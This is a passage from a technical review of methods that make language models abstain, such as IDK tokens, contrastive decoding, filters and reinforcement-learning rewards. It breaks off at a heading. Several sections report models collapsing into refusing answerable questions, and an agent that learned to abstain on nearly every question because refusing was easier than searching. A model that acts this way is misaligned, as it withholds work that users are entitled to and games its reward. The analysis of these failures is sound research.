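*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same loss during supervised fine-tuning. Its method, SEAL, addresses the problem that training a model on answers outside its existing knowledge can make it more likely to make up facts. In the main experiments, the system generates several candidate answers in parallel and penalizes those in which the special token has a high probability at many steps. The model never emits the token, which helps choose among answers but doesn't determine whether the model gives one.

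With Llama-3-8B, SEAL answered 39.0% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the gain could come from SEAL's wider search, which kept eight candidates while the ordinary model used greedy decoding.

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, removed this difference when they used SEAL as a baseline for their own method. They kept its training loss and its penalty but not the search over candidates. The table shows the average over three factual tests:

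| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 71.4 |

SEAL helped one model, hurt another and made no real difference to the third. The two question-answering tests in this average supplied relevant documents with each question, so they depended less on what the model already knew. Even so, the results give little reason to expect the loss alone to help reliably.

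### Putting the token before or after the answer

Refusal tokens come first in the reply, so the model has to commit before it has written an answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tests whether a later decision works better, using an approach called knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. For each training question, the base model gives five answers, each after a different set of worked examples. The share that another language model judges correct becomes the question's knowledge score, $k$. The question then receives a training weight of

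$$w = \frac{5k + 1}{6}$$

A question has a weight of 1 if the model always answers it correctly, two-thirds if the model is right three times out of five, and one-sixth if it is never right. For questions the model never gets right, the training reply is the correct answer followed by an IDK token, so the tuned model can give its best guess and mark it as doubtful.

The researchers compared this design with two others, one that puts the token before the answer and one that replaces the answer with the token. They tested Llama 3.2-3B on general questions from HaluEval, medical exam questions from MedQA and science questions from SciQ. The model marked fewer correct answers as doubtful when the token came last. On HaluEval, it marked 11.4% of them, compared with 26.8% when the token came first.

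However, putting the token last left many more wrong answers unmarked. The table, calculated from the paper's accuracy and marking rates, shows what users would receive per 100 questions if a system withheld every marked answer.

| Dataset | Token first: right | Token first: wrong | Token last: right | Token last: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 22 | 16 | 26 | 31 |
| MedQA | 9 | 20 | 15 | 40 |
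| SciQ | 53 | 19 | 60 | 29 |

When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, putting the token first scores better on all three datasets. The researchers prefer to put it last, based on a combined measure that rewards marking wrong answers and penalizes marking right ones. These results don't show which position gives the better signal, because the researchers did not compare the two versions at the same coverage.

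Replacing the answer with the token gave about as many right answers as putting the token before the answer, at 21, 7.5 and 53 per 100 questions. Replacing the answer also means the system cannot show the user a doubtful answer with a warning.

Placing the token at the end of the reply provides more evidence but saves no computation, as with detectors that read finished answers. In this position, the token's probability stayed near zero until the reply was almost complete. If the system displays text as the model writes it, the user reads the answer before the warning.

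Training with the token also reduced accuracy. With the knowledge weights but no IDK token, Llama 3.2-3B averaged 39.2% on the three datasets, and adding the token lowered this to 37.0%. For Qwen 2.5-3B, the average fell from 41.2% to 40.0%. These figures count answers marked with the token as correct if their content is correct, so the drop does not include correct answers that a system withholds.

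The training labels identify only questions that the model got wrong, which limits what the token can detect. On two datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, NEC and RefuNQ, the model marked about two-thirds of the unanswerable questions and about half of the answerable ones. On a third, SelfAware, it marked 42.0% of the answerable questions but only 16.2% of the unanswerable ones. Most of the questions that a system relying on the token would have declined there were answerable. The other methods tested on SelfAware had the same problem, so a better knowledge score alone is unlikely to solve it. Detecting unanswerable questions may require examples of them in the training data.

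## Changing the decoding or filtering the reply

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and either alter the decoding, which is how the system picks each token, or check the reply before the user sees it. Altering the decoding requires access to the logits.

### Contrastive decoding with abstention

Contrastive decoding runs a model under different conditions and uses the differences between the resulting scores to choose the next token. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds an option to abstain. Its method, CDA, is for systems that give the model a retrieved passage along with the question. The model should abstain if it does not already know the answer and the passage does not contain it.

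At each token, CDA runs the model on three prompts:

- the question alone, which gives the logits $d^p$;
- the question with the passage, which gives $d^c$;
- the question with the passage and an instruction to reply "Unknown" if unsure, which gives $d^a$.

It then mixes the three sets of logits and picks the token with the highest result:

$$d = w^p d^p + w^c d^c + (1 - w^p - w^c)\, d^a$$

The weights depend on entropy, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. CDA compares the entropy $H$ for the real prompt with the entropy $\bar H$ for the same prompt with placeholders instead of the question and passage. A source that lowers the entropy has told the model something, so its score is

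$$r = \frac{\max(\bar H - H,\ 0)}{\bar H}$$

The weights are then $w^p = (r^p)^2/(r^p + r^c)$ and $w^c = (r^c)^2/(r^p + r^c)$.

Suppose a user asks who was mayor of a small town in 1920, and the passage names only a later mayor, Smith. The entropy is 2.0 with placeholders, 1.8 with the question alone and 1.4 with the passage. The scores are therefore 0.1 and 0.3, and the weights are 0.025 for the question alone, 0.225 for the passage and 0.75 for the abstention prompt.

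| Token | Question alone | With passage | With instruction to abstain | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Smith" | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.475 |
| "Unknown" | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4.225 |

"Unknown" scores higher overall, although "Smith" scores higher under two of the three prompts. If the passage did name the mayor for 1920, the entropy with the passage might fall to 0.2. The passage would then get a weight of 0.81 and the abstention prompt 0.18. With the same logits for these two tokens, "Smith" would score 4.63 and "Unknown" 2.53.

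### A sign error in the formula

The formula for $r$ above reverses the one in the preprint, which subtracts $\bar H$ from $H$. The preprint's formula gives more weight to a source that makes the model less certain, which contradicts the paper's description. In the mayor example, it would make both scores zero, and the next step would divide zero by zero. Kim and colleagues' 2025 conference version has the same formula as the preprint.

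A web summary of the method by Kim and colleagues calls the score a "relative entropy reduction" and says the two weights add to at most 1. Both statements fit the reversed sign. With the printed sign, if both sources raised the entropy from 2.0 to 5.0, each would get a weight of 0.75 and the abstention prompt would get −0.5. The method's good results suggest that the mistake is in the printed formula, not the code, so anyone who implements CDA from the paper should reverse the sign.

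### What CDA gains

To test CDA, Kim and colleagues first measured what each model knew by sampling ten answers to each question without a passage. They kept only questions that the model got right at least eight times or never. They then paired each question separately with a passage that contained the answer and a similar one that did not help. In a quarter of the resulting cases, the model lacks the knowledge and has the unhelpful passage, so the question is unanswerable. Leaving out questions that the model sometimes gets right makes the test easier than real use.

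On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3 8B had an answer F1 of 60.2 with the abstention prompt alone and 72.1 with CDA. Abstention F1 rose only from 52.1 to 55.5. The table shows what happens per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's scores. (The paper's formula for coverage includes needless abstentions, but its scores agree with one another only if coverage leaves them out.)

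| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Proper abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding without abstention | 62.4 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Abstention prompt | 38.4 | 14.0 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
| Most certain prompt | 49.0 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| CDA | 52.3 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| CDA with momentum | 53.2 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Compared with the abstention prompt, CDA halves needless abstentions but abstains on fewer unanswerable questions (61% instead of 76%). Its abstention F1 is higher only because a larger share of its abstentions are correct. CDA gives about 14 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, so it scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.7 times the credit for a right one.

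The "most certain prompt" method compares the entropy of the first token under the three prompts, then generates the whole reply using the prompt with the lowest entropy. It achieves most of CDA's gain for this model with far less computation. CDA's advantage was larger on Llama-2 7B, where answer F1 was 66.9 against 55.0. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, CDA's abstention F1 with Llama-2 7B was 42.4, lower than the 48.7 of the abstention prompt alone.

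The momentum version carries over 70% of each weight from the previous token, which prevents sudden switches between sources. In one case, plain CDA began a correct answer with "International Bank" from the model's own knowledge, then finished it with the name of a different bank from an irrelevant passage. The momentum version answered correctly.

Kim and colleagues also tested CDA with passages from a real retrieval system. With Llama-3 8B on Natural Questions, CDA scored 54.3 on a combined measure of right answers and avoided errors, only slightly more than the 53.7 for the most certain prompt.

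CDA runs the model five times for each token, three times for the prompts and twice for the placeholder versions. The placeholder prompts are short, and generating 100 answers took 2.4 to 2.75 times as long as ordinary decoding with the passage.

Low entropy also does not mean that a source is correct. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* assumes that every passage is factual, and *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the weights "do not certify that a source is true". A passage that clearly states something false could lower the entropy as much as a true one, and CDA would then favour the false answer.

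### Later changes to decoding

Contrastive decoding can also suppress abstention. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, studied a version for images that runs the model on a photo and a distorted copy, then subtracts part of the second result from the first. This favours answers that depend on what the photo shows. On a test of naming dishes, nine models abstained 3 times in 21,816 replies.

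Telling the model to abstain when unsure helps less than one might expect. If both runs include the instruction, the model often responds to it more strongly with the distorted photo, and the subtraction then removes that response. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore add the instruction in a separate run:

$$s = g + \alpha\,(c - r)$$

Here $g$ is the result for the original photo with the instruction, $c$ the result for the same photo without it, and $r$ the result for the distorted photo without it. The operator can change the strength of the contrast, $\alpha$, without changing the effect of the instruction. For a photo of beef carpaccio that one model could not identify, the wrong answer "Toast" led abstention by 0.19 when both runs had the instruction. With the new formula, abstention led by 0.42.

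The method still loses right answers. LLaVA-Mistral's wrong answers fell from about 62% to 26% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 38% to 28%. The method also has to run the model three times for each token, and it has no effect if the model ignores the instruction, as Gemma-3 did on the dishes.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also adapted CDA to images for comparison, with poor results on some models. Qwen3-VL named 54% of the dishes correctly with ordinary decoding but under 3% with CDA. They attribute such failures to negative weights on the abstention prompt. Only the printed formula, not the reversed one, can produce negative weights, so they may have used it. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of how CDA performs as intended.

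AdaCD, the method in *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), adjusts decoding to each request, whereas a fixed logit bias on a refusal token shifts every response in the same direction. AdaCD compares the model's token probabilities with and without an extreme safety instruction to identify the tokens that lead towards a refusal, then makes them more or less likely depending on the request. On average over five datasets, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

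*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) describes a decoder that falls back to the question alone when the passage is uninformative. This keeps the passage from spoiling an answer the model already had right, but it does not help when neither the passage nor the model has the answer.

Some systems restrict the decoder to a fixed list of outputs, such as the names of the tools a model may call. If the list has no entry for abstaining, the model cannot abstain even when its confidence is low. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) therefore includes "None" in the list when it tests whether such restrictions make models abstain less.

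### Detecting a refusal from its first token

A system can often recognise a refusal before the model has written it. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) record the probabilities for the first token of the reply, find the three most similar cases in a set of labelled chats, and predict the majority label among them. Unlike the commit–abstain margin, this method does not need a list of words that open a refusal.

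They tested the method on about 3,000 chats in four classes: refusals, replies to thanks, replies to greetings, and ordinary answers. Accuracy was 99.4% to 99.8% on five open models. It was 97.4% on GPT-4o and 97.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose interfaces gave only the 20 most probable tokens. The method also detected refusals requested by a developer. When a system prompt banned giving a recipe for Black Forest cake, the first-token probabilities for a recipe request moved close to those for refusals of harmful requests.

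The detector would probably be less accurate on ordinary traffic than these figures suggest. The labels reflect how the researchers built the chats, not how the model replied, so a harmful prompt counts as a refusal even if the model would have answered it. Many prompts also appear twice, once alone and once after an earlier exchange, so the test may include near-copies of the labelled chats. Some requests that lacked necessary information, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence, were labelled as ordinary answers but looked like refusals to the detector, which may have been right.

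Stopping early avoids generating the rest of the refusal, but the model still has to process the prompt and produce one token. Kainan and Zychlinski expect significant savings but do not measure them. If replies averaged 400 tokens and 2% of them were 50-token refusals, stopping those refusals after one token would save about 0.25% of all generated tokens. The savings would be larger for a service that refuses more often or writes longer refusals.

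For reasoning models, Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty reasoning section and then examined the first token of the reply. In normal use, the model writes its reasoning before that token, and this often takes the most computation. Detecting a refusal early may therefore be more useful for sending the request to another model, or for replacing a vague refusal with a helpful message, than for saving computation.

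### A filter that checks for support

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* tests a filter, called a gate, that needs only the text of the replies and no token probabilities. The gate combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- $A$, the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority;
- $P$, the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a reworded one;
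- $C$, the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the supplied text.

It withholds the answer if the support deficit, $S = 1 - (A + P + C)/3$, exceeds 0.55.

The main test has 50 items, of which ten can be answered from the supplied text. The model should abstain on the other 40, either because the text is missing, irrelevant, contradictory or lacks the answer, or because the model is told to answer an unanswerable question confidently. The test compares the plain model, the model with an instruction to abstain, the gate, and a composite that abstains if either the instructed model or the gate does. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, hallucination and abstention as percentages of all items, and correct abstentions count as accurate.

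| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 62 / 38 / 42 | 70 / 30 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 30 |
| Instruction | 98 / 0 / 82 | 98 / 0 / 82 | 94 / 6 / 76 |
| Gate | 80 / 20 / 60 | 82 / 18 / 62 | 76 / 24 / 56 |
| Composite | 98 / 0 / 82 | 98 / 0 / 82 | 96 / 4 / 78 |

On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone eliminated hallucinations and adding the gate changed nothing, so the results for these models do not support the paper's conclusion that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. On GPT-3.5-turbo, using both got one more item right than using the instruction alone. A program that abstained on every item would score 80%, about the same as the gate alone.

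The gate did worst when two sources contradicted each other. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it let through answers to 7 of these 10 items. The model picked one source and consistently repeated its answer in words that appeared in the text. An answer with $A$ = 0.67, $P$ = 0.46 and $C$ = 0.26, the lowest values in these cases, has a support deficit of 0.54 and just passes. The paper suggests adding a separate check for contradictions in the sources.

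The second test has 100 questions with no supplied text and counts every answer as a hallucination. The table shows how often each system abstained.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Gate | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Composite | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The gate clearly helps GPT-3.5-turbo, which often fails to follow the instruction. But $C$ is always zero when there is no text, so the gate is already biased towards abstaining. This test cannot measure the downside of that bias.

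The first test also provides little evidence about how often the gate wrongly declines answerable questions. It declined none of the 10 answerable items, but a gate that wrongly declined a quarter of such questions would still have about a 6% chance of this result. The items are also handmade, and all three models are older ones from a single developer. The paper says the composite uses 22 model calls per question, although the steps it lists add up to only seven. Even seven calls are hard to justify for a model that follows the instruction to abstain.

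### Safety classifiers and false blocks

A safety classifier checks replies for harmful content rather than unsupported claims. It may read the finished reply or monitor the text as the model writes it. If it detects harmful content, the system can block the reply, send the request to a more restricted model, or offer partial help. The false-block rate is the share of harmless replies that the classifier stops.

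Even when a classifier has a low false-block rate, most of its blocks can be mistakes, because harmful replies are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose 1 in 1,000 replies is harmful, and the classifier blocks 90% of those along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million replies, it blocks 900 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 85% of its blocks are mistakes. Reducing the false-block rate to 0.05% would lower that share to about 36%.

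On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier with a 0.5% false-block rate would look almost perfect, with under 1% of its blocks mistaken. An operator therefore needs to measure false blocks on ordinary traffic, where harmful content is usually rarer. Rerouting a request to another model inconveniences the user less than blocking it if that model can still answer, so the operator should count reroutes and blocks separately.

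## Training the model to abstain

A developer can also train the model to abstain in ordinary words, without a special token or a threshold. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good replies, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Both can make the model abstain on questions it would have answered correctly, and with reinforcement learning it may abstain on every question.

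### Labels that teach too much refusal

R-Tuning, a supervised method from 2023, runs the model on every question in a training set and checks its answers. It keeps the correct answer as the training target when the model was right and replaces it with "I don't know" when the model was wrong.

Models trained to abstain answer many fewer questions correctly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier test in which the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly fell from 45% to 29% after this training.

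One cause of over-refusal is that similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model can correctly name the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbour. The model's hidden states for the two questions are almost the same, but the training data pairs one with an answer and the other with "I don't know", so the model may learn to decline both.

The other cause is that labels record what the model knew before training, and fine-tuning can help it answer questions it used to get wrong. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on questions it already answered well, then retested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The probability it gave the correct option rose in 69% of the cases where it had been below 50%. This figure includes even tiny rises, so the share of labels that became wrong may be far lower. On TriviaQA, only 12% to 22.5% of such questions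 improved.

Their method, CRaFT, filters the training questions for both problems. It measures how often the model is right and how certain it is, and then builds the training set as follows:

- For questions the model usually gets right, it keeps the answer and prefers the questions on which the model is most certain.
- For questions the model usually gets wrong, it uses "I don't know" and prefers the questions on which the model is least certain.
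- It drops wrongly answered questions that improved after the brief fine-tuning.

This selection tends to leave out questions on which the model is confidently wrong, so the model is rarely trained to abstain on them.

The table shows results for Llama-3 8B. Each cell gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
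| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0.0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0.0 |
| Prompt to abstain | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, but it abstained more than R-Tuning in seven of eight model-dataset combinations and gave fewer right answers in the same seven. On MMLU, it gave 10.6 fewer right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than R-Tuning. Both methods' training sets contained four "I don't know" examples for every answer, which may explain some of the over-refusal.

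Zhu and colleagues judge CRaFT better using a score that adds points for right answers and subtracts a penalty for wrong ones. They set the penalty so that the original model scores zero, which makes it higher when that model is more accurate. For Llama-3, the penalty is about 0.7 on Natural Questions and 4.1 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With a penalty of 1 on every benchmark, CRaFT beats R-Tuning by 1.4 points on MMLU and loses by 1.8 on ARC.

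Later tests showed that R-Tuning's abstentions can spread to unrelated tasks, much as training on temporal refusals made a model decline ordinary trivia. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B on factual questions with a stricter version of R-Tuning, which used "I don't know" as the target answer only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The model then abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The share it answered correctly fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 16.3% to 6.4%.

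### A reward with three values

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This avoids fixed labels because the scores depend on what the model can currently do. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL method gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%.

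TruthRL uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of replies, scores them and compares each score with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$ and $\text{sd}$ is the standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

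Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1 8B, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell again gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions.

| Method | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
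| R-Tuning | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

When given documents, TruthRL gave more right answers than the prompted model and about a third as many wrong ones. Compared with training that rewarded only accuracy, it gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the credit for a right one. On GSM8K, it got 84.6% right and 12.7% wrong and abstained on 2.7%, so its abstentions did not spread as R-Tuning's did.

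Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B's abstentions rose from 15.9% to 68.5% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the cutoff. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied cutoff | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
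| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that a reward of zero for abstaining works best because it gives the highest total of right minus wrong answers, but an abstention also counts as zero in that total. If each abstention counts for half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with zero scores 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much the operator values an abstention.

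Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in every sample before training. Right answers fell from 56.6% to 54.6% and wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. They attribute this to labels that are not updated as the model learns, the same problem CRaFT is designed to solve.

None of these rewards depends on how helpful an abstention is, so a bare "I don't know" gets the same reward as a reply that explains which information is missing.

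### How abstention can take over

Suppose a model samples eight replies to a question, of which six are wrong and two are abstentions. TruthRL's reward is −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention, so the average is −0.75. The abstentions are 0.75 above the average and the wrong answers 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.73 for the abstentions and −0.58 for the wrong answers, so training makes abstaining more likely.

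Abstaining is the better choice for this question. But the same weights produce the replies to every question, so the update can also make the model abstain on questions it would get right. Once all eight replies to a question are abstentions, they all receive a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no learning signal, even if the model could now answer it.

Training can still make abstaining more likely when one of the sampled answers is right. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, then one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions average −0.5, and abstaining is 0.5 above that average. The right answer is reinforced more strongly, but abstaining becomes less likely only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

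Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this failure the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They trained Llama-3.1 8B on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. Larger batches made the problem less severe, but accuracy still dropped early in training. Most groups that mixed abstentions with other replies contained no right answer.

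Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse when this happens. In their mathematical model, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every training question loses points on average. With TruthRL's reward, this means that the model is right less than half the time.
- Easy and hard questions share a limited internal signal that determines whether the model answers, so pressure to abstain on hard questions also affects easy ones.
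- The model can choose to abstain during training.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, but this may not prevent collapse into always abstaining. If the model answers with probability $\pi$, the reward and the KL penalty both affect its decision whether to answer in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Both effects therefore weaken as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward would think that training was going well.

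Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 held-out easy questions. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

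In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It partly recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but its average probability of answering the easy questions reached only 0.65.

These experiments show that collapse can make a model refuse questions it can answer, but they don't measure how common collapse is. Che and colleagues designed the training mixture to meet the first condition. They also made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and did not test refusals in free text. The runs by Gao and colleagues partly address these limitations, because their models did not use a special first token and were wrong more often than right before training.

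Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training data may not have met the first condition. This explanation fits Llama-3.1 on CRAG with documents, where the prompted model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. It fits Qwen2.5 without documents less well, since that model answered 30.6% of the CRAG test questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly. After TruthRL training, it still answered 24.9% correctly, with 8.7% incorrect and 66.4% abstentions. If the training questions were equally hard, the model must have distinguished easy questions from hard ones well enough not to meet the second condition.

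### Changing the reward to prevent collapse

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each group of replies. Abstaining earns 1 if no reply in the group is right, and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any reply is right. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a right answer don't push the model towards abstaining. In the second, all questions use KARL's own reward.

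The table gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions. BioASQ consists of biomedical questions, which were not part of the training.

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | Llama-3.1 8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 9.3 / 3.3 / 87.4 | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 |
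| TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |

KARL gives more right answers than TruthRL but also more wrong ones. On BioASQ, it gives 18.7 more right answers and 5.5 more wrong ones, so it scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 3.4. For Qwen on Natural Questions, it gives 14.4 more right answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, so TruthRL scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.75.

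Part of the reason is that KARL's reward lowers the cutoff. An abstention earns 1 only if every other reply in the group fails. If the other seven replies in a group of eight are all answers, each with probability $p$ of being right, all seven fail with probability $(1-p)^7$. Abstaining then earns $2(1-p)^7 - 1$ on average and answering earns $2p - 1$. These are equal when $p$ is about 20%, so a model that maximised this reward would answer at much lower confidence than one trained with TruthRL. The cutoff rises as more of the other replies are abstentions, and reaches 50% when only one of them is an answer.

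The mix of rewards in the first stage also affects the results. When Gao and colleagues used the simpler reward for every question in that stage, Llama stopped abstaining and didn't start again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. It ended with 55.5% right answers and 44.5% wrong ones. Using only KARL's own reward throughout gave 36.0% right answers, 14.0% wrong ones and 50.0% abstentions, close to TruthRL's results.

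Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, vary the reward continuously. They estimate the chance $p$ of a right answer from the share of correct attempts in a group, and set the value of abstaining at $1 - 2p$. They object that TruthRL's reward fixes the cutoff at 50% however hard the question is.

However, their varying reward has the same cutoff as TruthRL. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, abstaining is worth $1-2p$ and answering is worth $2p-1$, and these are equal when $p$ is one half. At a 30% chance of being right, abstaining is worth 0.4 and answering −0.4, a gap of 0.8, compared with 0.4 under TruthRL. The varying reward therefore doubles the gap but does not change which choice is favoured.

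Pan and colleagues recommend a version of TIAR that calculates the advantages with TruthRL's reward and then adds $1-2p$ to those of the abstentions. This avoids weakening the signal for right answers, as changing the reward itself did. But in the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises the abstentions' advantage from 1.73 to 2.73. TIAR therefore pushes harder than TruthRL towards abstaining in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for collapse.

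The measured effect is small. Across the datasets in AbstentionBench, the model trained with TIAR correctly answered 72.6% of the questions that had reference answers, compared with 72.7% for TruthRL's reward. TIAR's abstention F1 averaged 71.9 and was higher than with TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the datasets were independent, a method with no effect would score higher on at least 17 of them about 36% of the time. Adding only 0.3 times the adjustment made both accuracy and F1 collapse, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Pan and colleagues trained each version only once. Their measures do not include error rates or overall abstention rates.

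AWA-RL, from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, is for agents that search Wikipedia before they answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward for abstaining starts from

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that question before this training and $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 1, answering beats abstaining when $p$ is above 50%. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, this happens above about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward for abstaining when the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch, and raises it when the agent abstains too rarely.

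The table shows averages over three datasets for Qwen2.5 7B. Some agents learned how to search from 5,000 examples before starting reinforcement learning, and others skipped this step.

| Start | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Fixed at 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| No examples | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| No examples | AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
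| Examples | Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Examples | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Examples | AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Examples | AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Without the examples, a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made the agent abstain on nearly every question. An agent that maximised its reward would have attempted any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right. Zhang, Fan and colleagues say this happened because refusing is much easier than a multi-step search. If the untrained agent succeeded on more than 5% of questions, this collapse does not meet Che and colleagues' first condition, so their analysis may not cover every way that training can lead to constant abstention.

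AWA-RL prevented the collapse, but after training on examples, it gave only about 2 more right answers per 100 questions than a fixed reward at a similar abstention rate. Its adjustment can help only while the agent still answers sometimes. If every reply in a group is an abstention, the adjustment lowers all their rewards by the same amount and the advantages stay at zero.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also warn that a reward that depends on past success may teach an agent to abstain more often on questions about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, because language models often know less about these topics.

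### Training one model for any confidence target

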